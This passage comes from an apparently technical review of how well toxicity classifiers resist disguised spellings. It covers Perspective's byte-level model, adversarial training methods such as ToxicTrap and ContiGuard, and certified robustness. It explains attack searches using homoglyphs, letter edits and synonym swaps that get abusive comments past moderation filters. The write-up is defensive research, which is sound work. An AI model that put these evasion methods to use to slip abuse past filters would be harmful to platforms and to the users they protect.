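The team then fine-tuned the byte model and mT5-small on a version of Civil Comments with 30% of the letters altered.

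| Model | AUC on unaltered text, before this training | AUC on altered text, after this training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller byte model | about 0.860 | 0.860 |
| mT5-small | 0.866 | 0.845 |

Training on disguised comments also taught the models about Civil Comments itself. Neither model had been fine-tuned on that dataset before, so some of the recovery may have come from learning what its commenters write and how its raters label it. Lees and colleagues describe the byte model's performance as fully recovered, but the model might have scored above 0.860 on unaltered text if it had received the same amount of training on unaltered comments. Both models had the benefit of training on the dataset, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the claim of full recovery.

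#### How far the test resembles an attack

Lees and colleagues wanted a controlled and difficult test for comparing models, and they warn that the altered comments don't represent a realistic range of adversarial examples. The program altered harmless words as often as insults, whereas a person disguising an insult would probably leave the rest of the comment alone.

The high perturbation rates may also violate the label-preservation condition. If a program removes both vowels from "stupid" and replaces two of its consonants, few readers will recognise the word. Part of the drop in AUC at 50% may therefore come from comments that people couldn't have rated correctly either.

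The substitutes include digits and punctuation but not the full range of Unicode lookalikes. A classifier that reads bytes has no built-in advantage with these lookalikes, because it can learn that Latin o and Cyrillic о are interchangeable only from text in which people have swapped them. Eger and colleagues' character-based classifier had the same difficulty in 2019.

### Which languages Jigsaw switched

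On 9 December 2021, Jigsaw deployed the larger byte model for ten new languages: Arabic, Simplified Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Hindi, Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English and written in Latin letters), Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Polish. The obfuscation test had used the smaller model, so it didn't directly measure the deployed one.

The existing models stayed in use for English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish at that launch. English users could try the new model only by requesting a separate experimental score. Lees and colleagues are inconsistent about Russian, listing it once among the languages still on the old models and once among those where the new model was available. They planned to move the remaining languages to the new model over time.

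No public announcement confirms that Perspective switched English to the byte-reading model. Jigsaw states on Perspective's research page that this model "is used in PerspectiveAPI", but doesn't list the languages. Wunderlin reported in late 2022 that the languages already available still used the older model. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), which used Perspective on German tweets, describes Perspective's models as based on BERT, though that description may come from older documentation.

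Changes in the scores offer better evidence. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, compared English scores from before September 2020 with new ones from February 2023. This rescoring moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic. Some language-model outputs first scored more recently also got different results, and the team found no announcement that explained changes of this size. One result for a language model dated July 2022 had changed by April 2023, so Jigsaw must have updated the English classifier between those dates.

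The largest individual changes look like those one would expect from a classifier that had stopped relying on whole words:

| Text | Before September 2020 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you developing an IoT product" | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| A username without spaces that contains a swear word | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| A sentence with a mild swear word masked by an asterisk | 0.23 | 0.67 |

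"IoT" and "arthropods" are rare words that a fixed vocabulary might omit, and the old model apparently treated them as signs of toxicity. The new model detected a swear word inside a longer string and another with a missing letter. But a subword model could do all of this too. Pozzobon and colleagues selected these examples for their large score changes, some of which ordinary retraining could have caused.

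Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. That cut-off fits the byte model better than BERT. Lees and colleagues had pretrained their byte model on texts of up to 512 bytes, while BERT's limit of 512 tokens usually allows about 2,000 characters of English. Jigsaw could also have chosen the cut-off for another reason.

This evidence makes it more likely than not that Perspective had moved English to a byte-reading model by early 2023, but it isn't proof. If that move had happened, Perspective's losses in the 2026 DynEscape test are evidence that a byte reader in regular use can still fail badly against carefully chosen edits. Otherwise, the losses are no evidence about byte readers.

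Perspective's closure leaves little time to find out, although Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million existing texts from 77 datasets.

### Speed in service

Removing the decoder and shortening the sequence made the byte model fast enough for a public service. Lees and colleagues measured how many training steps each version completed per second on the same hardware.

| Version | Steps per second |
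|---|---|
| T5 with bytes | 18.3 |
| With the Charformer design | 26.5 |
| With the decoder removed (smaller model) | 32.9 |
| Larger model | 15.0 |

In production, the larger model typically took about 200 milliseconds to score a comment. It handled only about 15 requests per second for the ten new languages, compared with the 5,800 per second that Perspective averaged in February 2021. Nearly all of Perspective's users therefore still used the older models in early 2022.

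The smaller model took 45 milliseconds in a load test with 1,000 requests per second on one of Google's specialised chips. At that rate, six chips could have handled Perspective's average traffic, although busy periods would have required more. Lees and colleagues hoped to switch to this model later. They also found the service easier to maintain because one model covered many languages and they didn't have to match a vocabulary file to each version.

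### Byte-level models in 2025 and 2026

No newer toxicity classifier that reads bytes seems to have been tested as thoroughly as Jigsaw's. Recent research on reading bytes is mainly about general language models, and it supports the idea that models that read bytes withstand spelling changes better.

*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) combines a small model that reads the bytes of each word with a larger one that processes the resulting word vectors. This combined model lost less accuracy than a subword model when a program scrambled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word of a prompt. When the prompt was written entirely in capitals, the subword model lost three times as much accuracy as the combined model. The design resembles older networks that built word vectors from letters, so deleting all the spaces could still be a problem for it.

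In Altıntaş and colleagues' comparison of tokenizers, spelling errors reduced ByT5's performance by only about 4% in English and 6% in other languages. However, ByT5 also needed the most units to represent a text, so it required more computation.

*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) tested edits closer to those in toxic comments: added spaces, deleted letters, repeated letters and changed capitals. Two byte-level models that group bytes into chunks did much better than a version of Llama 3.2 with an ordinary tokenizer. The models had to choose a sensible continuation of a text, which they can often do without understanding every word, whereas a toxicity score may depend on a single insult.

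Better resistance can come with lower accuracy on unaltered text. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) measured both on programming problems, using changes such as different spacing, renamed functions and reworded instructions. The last column is the score on the altered problems divided by the score on the original ones.

| Model | Solved, original | Solved, altered | Share retained |
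|---|---|---|---|
| Subword tokenizer | 32.9% | 14.9% | 45% |
| Bytes | 26.2% | 18.7% | 71% |
| Trained on both | 32.9% | 19.1% | 58% |

The model in the last row trained mostly on text compressed by a tokenizer, along with some raw bytes. It matched the subword model on the original problems and slightly beat the byte model on the altered ones. Most of the byte model's advantage came from changes to spacing and indentation, which break up a tokenizer's familiar pieces much as "i d i o t" does. In a toxicity classifier, the same approach might avoid the small loss in English accuracy that Jigsaw's byte models had compared with BERT, but the programming results don't show whether it would.

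## Training classifiers on altered text

Developers can also add disguised comments to a classifier's training data, each with the same label as the original comment. The classifier can then learn that "id.iot" is as toxic as "idiot", so the site doesn't need a separate program to restore the spelling. Hosseini and colleagues suggested this method, called adversarial training, for Perspective in 2017. It works well against edits like those in the training data and much less well against others. It can also teach a classifier to treat unusual spelling itself as a sign of abuse.

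### Three practices with one name

Researchers use the term "adversarial training" for three practices, which differ in how a program produces the altered texts.

| Practice | How the program chooses edits | When it makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | At random or by a fixed rule, without consulting the classifier | Before training |
| Training on a fixed set of attacks | By searching for edits that fool the classifier | Once, after an initial round of training |
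| Repeated adversarial training | By searching for edits that fool the current version of the classifier | Again and again during training |

Lees and colleagues used augmentation, training on comments with 30% of the letters altered. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a widely applicable toolkit with separate modules for augmentation and adversarial training.

Augmenting the training data with random edits takes little compute, but many of the edits miss the insult or produce spellings that the classifier already handles. A search against the classifier finds spellings that it gets wrong. Once the classifier has learned those, it may have new weaknesses that only another search would find.

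### The objective, and why text needs a search

Repeated adversarial training tries to solve a min-max problem:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *x′* in *S*(*x*) of *L*(*θ*, *x′*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the classifier's parameters, *x* for a training text, *y* for its label and *S*(*x*) for all texts that permitted edits can produce from *x*. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. The inner maximum selects the version of the text with the highest loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss.

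If a classifier gives three versions of a toxic comment scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, their losses under the usual formula, −ln(score), are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61. Training on versions picked at random reduces the average loss, 0.74, while min-max training reduces the largest, 1.61.

To protect accuracy on ordinary text, developers usually train on the original as well. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) minimises the average of this sum:

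*L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) + *α* × *L*(*θ*, *A*(*θ*, *x*, *y*), *y*)

*A* is the altered text that an attack program finds, and *α* is its weight. The paper sets *α* to 1, so the original and altered texts count equally. Because *A* depends on the parameters *θ*, the program should in principle repeat the attack whenever they change.

Generating altered images for training takes fairly little compute. The gradient of the loss shows how to change each pixel to increase the loss, so a program can adjust all the pixels slightly at once. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because a letter or word can only be replaced with another whole letter or word. A program can use the gradient to rank the words, but it still has to try actual misspellings or synonyms and check how each one changes the classifier's score.

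Developers can avoid the search by altering the word vectors instead of the words, as a method called FreeLB does. The resulting vectors usually don't match any real word, so they may not represent what an attacker can write. In tests reported in *AdaptDel* (2025), FreeLB remained vulnerable to some attacks that replace whole words.

### Random edits to likely insults

In 2019, Kurita and colleagues combined augmentation with a list of target words. They trained a simple classifier on 1.8 million public comments and took the 50,000 words it linked most strongly to toxicity. A program then altered these words in both the training and test data, and repeated stretches of harmless words at the end of comments. The table shows the results for BERT.

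| Training text | Test text | Wikipedia: recall / F1 | Tweets: recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.914 / 0.685 | 0.721 / 0.730 |
| Ordinary | Altered | 0.604 / 0.596 | 0.342 / 0.462 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.765 / 0.614 | 0.446 / 0.554 |
| Altered | Ordinary | 0.904 / 0.653 | 0.739 / 0.685 |

Training on altered text recovered about half of the lost recall on Wikipedia comments and about a quarter on tweets. F1 on the altered Wikipedia comments rose by only 0.018, because precision fell from about 59% to 51%. BERT's F1 on ordinary text also fell by 0.03 to 0.05.

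Even these gains depended on favourable conditions, since the training and test edits came from the same program and word list. Kurita and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily choose different words. They also doubt that an edit leaves a pattern a model can learn, because swapping two letters changes the pieces of one word differently from those of another. Training on "stuipd" may therefore do little to help a model recognise "mroon".

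No training set can list every altered spelling. If a writer can put any of 32 punctuation marks, or nothing, into each of the four gaps between the letters of "idiot", the word has 33⁴ spellings, or about 1.2 million. The model therefore has to learn to ignore the punctuation.

In the 2019 tests, the models that the edits had weakened most generally remained the weakest after training on altered text. Logistic regression, for example, reached a recall of only 0.632 on altered Wikipedia comments. The best recall, 0.799, came from averaging the scores of BERT and the denoising autoencoder after both had been trained this way.

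### ToxicTrap: attacking the classifier to train it

In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2023), Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues at Amazon Web Services used a search program called ToxicTrap to find training examples. They attacked three classifiers. Two were versions of DistilBERT, a smaller BERT, that they had trained on 1.48 million comments. One gave a single toxicity label, and the other gave separate labels such as insult and threat. The third, based on HateBERT, sorted tweets into harmless, offensive and hateful.

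ToxicTrap alters a toxic text that the classifier has labelled correctly, to get it labelled harmless. If the classifier can assign several labels to a text, the attack succeeds only when it selects "harmless" and none of the toxic labels. The recommended version uses the same kind of greedy search as TextBugger, but ranks words by replacing each one with an unknown token instead of removing it. It can insert, delete or swap letters, replace a letter with a homoglyph, or replace a word with one of its 20 nearest neighbours among word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together. It rejects any altered text that changes a word's part of speech, has a sentence-encoder similarity to the original below 0.84, or changes more than 10% of the words.

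On tweets, the attack changed 19% of the words on average, so the program evidently did not enforce the 10% limit there.

ToxicTrap succeeded mostly through synonyms, so the experiment mainly tests replaced words and only partly tests disguised spelling. Without character edits, the attack still succeeded against 96.8% and 95.9% of the comments and 66.7% of the tweets. Adding character edits raised these rates to 99.3%, 98.8% and 72.2%.

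#### One attack or several

Bespalov and colleagues compared training on examples from ToxicTrap alone with training on examples from five older attacks, including DeepWordBug and TextBugger. They then ran ToxicTrap again on each retrained classifier. This is a much harder test than reusing the old examples, because the attack can search for new weaknesses.

| Classifier | Attacks in training | Attack success rate | Queries per text | F1 on ordinary text |
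|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, one verdict | None | 99.3% | 48 | 0.823 |
| Comments, one verdict | ToxicTrap | 60.3% | 104 | 0.823 |
| Comments, several labels | None | 98.8% | 49 | 0.587 |
| Comments, several labels | ToxicTrap | 71.7% | 91 | 0.594 |
| Tweets | None | 72.2% | 48 | 0.730 |
| Tweets | ToxicTrap | 11.2% | 75 | 0.738 |
| Tweets | Five older attacks | 6.1% | 78 | 0.685 |

Training on ToxicTrap's own examples did not harm accuracy on ordinary text, but most attacks still succeeded against both comment classifiers. It roughly doubled the number of queries the attacker needed. Le and colleagues saw a similar limit when they trained BERT on real users' spellings.

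On tweets, training on examples from the five older attacks protected against ToxicTrap even better than training on ToxicTrap's own examples. Bespalov and colleagues describe this as robustness to an unseen attack, though only ToxicTrap's particular combination of edits was new to the classifier. The five attacks already included every kind of edit that ToxicTrap makes. The adapted TextBugger inserts, deletes and swaps letters and uses homoglyphs, and another of the five draws synonyms from the same 20 nearest neighbours as ToxicTrap.

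This protection also caused a larger drop in accuracy on ordinary tweets. F1 fell by 0.045, and recall, averaged over the three classes, fell from 0.710 to 0.641. AUC fell only from 0.935 to 0.932, so different thresholds might recover some of the loss.

The 6.1% may also understate what a determined attacker could do, because Bespalov and colleagues report only greedy attacks on the retrained classifiers. Before retraining, the greedy search succeeded on 72.2% of the tweets and needed 48 queries per tweet. A beam search, which follows several promising combinations of edits at once, succeeded on 90.1% but needed 442 queries per tweet.

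#### The cost of repeating the search

According to the team's pseudocode for training on several attacks, the program trains the classifier on ordinary text, attacks it once with each method, and then continues training on a mixture of original and altered texts. It doesn't repeat the attacks as the parameters change because that would take too many queries. The training set includes 71,273 toxic comments, so at 48 queries per comment, each round would take about 3.4 million queries.

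*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) reports that running a version of ToxicTrap against a classifier on 185,000 comments took about 30 hours on average. The training set is eight times as large, so a single pass over it would take about ten days at that rate.

### When all the altered examples are toxic

ToxicTrap alters only toxic texts, so all the examples it adds to the training data are toxic. A classifier could learn to treat unusual wording or spelling as a sign of toxicity. This would lower the attack success rate, which is measured only on toxic texts, but the classifier would also flag more harmless comments that contain typos. F1 on ordinary text might not reveal the problem if few of the harmless comments contain unusual spelling.

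For TaeBench, Zhu and colleagues collected 936,742 altered texts from 25 attacks, including 20 versions of ToxicTrap. Annotators judged only 88.5% of a sample to be toxic. One attack changed a complaint about "incompetent idiots" running Seattle into one about "capable geeks". Training on that text with its original toxic label would teach a classifier that "capable geeks" is abusive.

The team removed duplicates, texts with bad grammar or unnatural wording, and those that two models classified as harmless, leaving 264,672 texts. They then retrained Detoxify, an open-source classifier, on different mixtures of data.

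| Altered texts in training | Altered toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged | F1 on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 1.6% | 0.840 |
| Toxic, unfiltered | 22.9% | 23.8% | 0.826 |
| Toxic, filtered | 23.3% | 23.0% | 0.828 |
| Toxic, plus a few harmless | 22.8% | 20.6% | 0.830 |
| Toxic and harmless, balanced | 22.9% | 4.0% | 0.824 |

Training on altered toxic texts more than halved the misses but made false alarms on altered harmless texts about 15 times as common. Filtering out the bad examples hardly helped. Adding about 1,500 altered harmless texts to nearly 200,000 toxic ones helped only slightly, but a balanced mixture removed most of the false alarms without increasing the misses.

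The percentages in the false-alarm column are consistent with a test of only 126 texts, with 2 false alarms before training, 29 after training on filtered toxic texts and 5 after training on the balanced mixture. The sample is small, but a rise from 2 to 29 is too large to be chance. The harmless texts were unusually difficult because Zhu and colleagues chose ones that other classifiers had wrongly flagged, so the false-alarm rate for innocent misspellings is probably lower.

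### Training on one edit type and meeting another

A site can't know in advance which disguises its users will invent. In 2026, Kang and colleagues tested how well detectors trained on one type of edit handle other types, using the nine in DynEscape, whose harmless comments also contain edits. They fine-tuned BERT on 2,584 comments with one type of edit, tested it on all nine types, and repeated this for each type. The detectors did well on the type they were trained on but worse on almost all the others, and on many they were no better than chance.

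Kurita and colleagues cite a similar finding from machine translation. In a 2018 study by Belinkov and Bisk, training on artificial errors helped against similar artificial errors but not against errors that people make naturally.

If a detector is retrained each time a new type of edit appears, using only examples of that type, it partly loses its ability to detect earlier types, because training changes the parameters it used for them. Kang and colleagues measured this loss by training BERT on the nine types of edit one after another, in four different orders. They compared the result with eight existing methods for limiting the loss and with their own method, ContiGuard.

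| Training method | Average final accuracy | Range over four orders |
|---|---|---|
| One type after another | 78.3% | 74.1–80.5% |
| Best existing method against forgetting | 81.0% | 80.2–82.0% |
| All nine types at once | 85.9% | 85.5–86.3% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% | 85.7–87.6% |

ContiGuard clearly beat training on one type of perturbation after another, but it was only about as good as training on all nine types at once. Its 0.6-point lead over training on all nine is smaller than the 0.8-point spread in that method's results, where the order of the types shouldn't matter.

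Training on everything at once means storing all the old examples and reusing them each time a new type appears. Over nine updates, the detector would process 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 batches of 2,584 comments instead of 9. That is only about 116,000 comments, a small amount for BERT, so a site with this much data could retrain on all of it. Avoiding full retraining matters more when each update involves millions of comments.

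#### How ContiGuard works

ContiGuard adds three things to BERT. The one with the largest effect is a hint from a language model, GPT-4o-mini, about what the comment might mean and which parts suggest toxicity. The prompt makes the model work out how to find this information and why that approach makes sense before it gives an answer. BERT turns the comment and the hint into separate vectors, *p* and *a*, and ContiGuard combines them:

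*f* = (*p* + *w* × *a*) / (1 + *w*)

It calculates the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, from the differences between the two vectors. At 0 the hint has no influence, and at 1 it counts as much as the comment. The hints for "iiiddioot" and "id10t" can both contain "idiot", which gives the detector a link between two edits that look unrelated.

ContiGuard also tries to make BERT rely on the numbers in the combined vector that distinguish toxic from harmless text. It estimates how each number affects the probability of either label. A number that pushes both probabilities in the same direction is of little use, so training adjusts such numbers until they alone predict each label with a probability of 50%. To strengthen the useful numbers, training reverses the sign of the whole vector and trains BERT to predict the correct label from the result.

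ContiGuard stores a few representative comments from each earlier edit type and replays them during later training. A penalty keeps BERT's new vectors for these comments close to the old ones.

Kang and colleagues removed each part in turn to measure its contribution.

| Version | Average final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete ContiGuard | 86.5% |
| Without hints | 82.0% |
| Without the training on useful and less useful numbers | 85.7% |
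| Without stored comments | 84.7% |
| Without the penalty for changed vectors | 84.9% |

The hints account for most of the advantage. Without them, ContiGuard was only 1 point better than the best existing method and about 4 points worse than BERT trained on all nine types at once. BERT received no hints in that training, and the same hints might have raised its accuracy above that of the full ContiGuard. GPT-4o-mini was only 69.5% accurate when it judged the altered comments directly, so its guesses were more useful as hints for a trained detector than as final classifications.

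#### Results on human-written edits

Kang and colleagues built both DynEscape and ContiGuard, and the same program made the edits for training and testing, so the 86.5% doesn't show how ContiGuard would handle a tenth type of edit. Their test on NoisyHate is more independent, since its spellings come from real users and another team assembled it. ContiGuard was more accurate there than both GPT-4o-mini (80.1%) and the best detector in the dataset's original tests (67.2%). A faster version that uses no hints when it classifies comments was also more accurate than both.

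Training on 20% to 60% of the DynEscape data gave better results on NoisyHate than training on all of it. Kang and colleagues suggest that more training fitted the detector too closely to DynEscape's extreme edits. With 20% of the data, training took only about nine minutes per edit type. Kang and colleagues could generate their examples with a program, but a real site would also have to find and label examples of each new type of edit.

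In one example, the faster version recognised a swear word written with lookalike characters but missed it after later training on inserted symbols, while the full version still caught it. NoisyHate's creators started from toxic comments, so the test on it doesn't show how either version treats innocent misspellings.

### Proving that no edit will work

A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is safe, since the beam search disguised tweets that the other attacks couldn't. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no edit of a specified kind can change the classifier's label for a given text. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly with such a guarantee.

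Interval bound propagation calculates the range of values that each word's vector could take if someone replaced the word with any of its listed synonyms. It passes these ranges through the network to find the lowest and highest possible scores. In an invented example, a classifier starts from −1 and adds a weight for each insult, then converts the sum to a score. "Stupid" adds 2, and its synonyms "silly" and "foolish" add 1.2 and 1.5. "Idiot" adds 4, and its synonyms "fool" and "moron" add 3 and 3.8. The lowest possible sum for "you stupid idiot" is −1 + 1.2 + 3 = 3.2, which gives a score of 0.96, so all nine combinations are above a threshold of 0.8. The guarantee doesn't cover misspellings such as "you stuipd idoit". If the classifier recognises neither misspelled word, the sum is −1 and the score is 0.27.

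In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) applied certified training to Jigsaw's toxicity data, using interval bounds for a small convolutional network and SAFER for BERT. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms and bases its guarantee on how the classifier labels the resulting texts.

| Classifier | Certified accuracy, before → after | AUC, before → after |
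|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, interval bounds | 0.270 → 0.934 | 0.957 → 0.913 |
| BERT, SAFER | 0.950 → 0.967 | 0.914 → 0.918 |

The rise from 0.270 to 0.934 is less impressive than it looks because only about 8% of the comments in this dataset are toxic, according to Kurita and colleagues. A program that labelled every comment harmless would be about 92% accurate, and no edit could change its answer, so its certified accuracy would also be about 0.92. The fall in AUC shows that the network became worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Like the invented example, these guarantees cover synonyms but not misspellings.

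Interval bounds are also impractical for larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) explains that the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers, until they are too wide to prove anything about BERT. SAFER avoids this problem, but in the same paper's tests it lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82% while making the model somewhat more robust.

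#### Guarantees against misspellings

Randomized smoothing, which *Text-CRS* (2023) describes as applicable to any classifier, can also cover spelling changes. The version in *CERT-ED* (2024) makes many copies of a text, deletes each token with a fixed probability *p*, classifies the copies and takes the most common label. If an attacker changes *r* tokens, the probability that a copy loses all of them is *p*^*r*, and such a copy looks as it would have without the attack. The share of copies that the classifier labels toxic can therefore fall by at most 1 − *p*^*r*.

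Suppose *p* is 0.8 and the classifier labels 95% of the copies toxic. Changing one token can lower that share to 75% at worst, changing two to 59%, and changing three to 46%. A toxic majority is therefore guaranteed after two changes but not after three. Adding a single dot can use up both changes, because "id.iot" may replace one token with three.

Researchers seem to have tested guarantees of this kind only on other types of text. *AdaptDel* used film reviews, news and spam, and found that longer texts tolerate more deletion without a loss of accuracy. Short insults are much harder. At the same 80% deletion rate, a comment's only insult survives in 20% of the copies, while at least one of five insults survives in 67%.

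Lowering the deletion rate would not solve this problem, because the guarantee covers every change to a token, including changes that remove the abuse. "You are an idiot" and "you are an angel" differ by one word, so a classifier that labels both correctly can't have a guarantee against one-word changes for either sentence. A useful guarantee for short comments would have to cover only edits that leave a comment people still read as the same insult.
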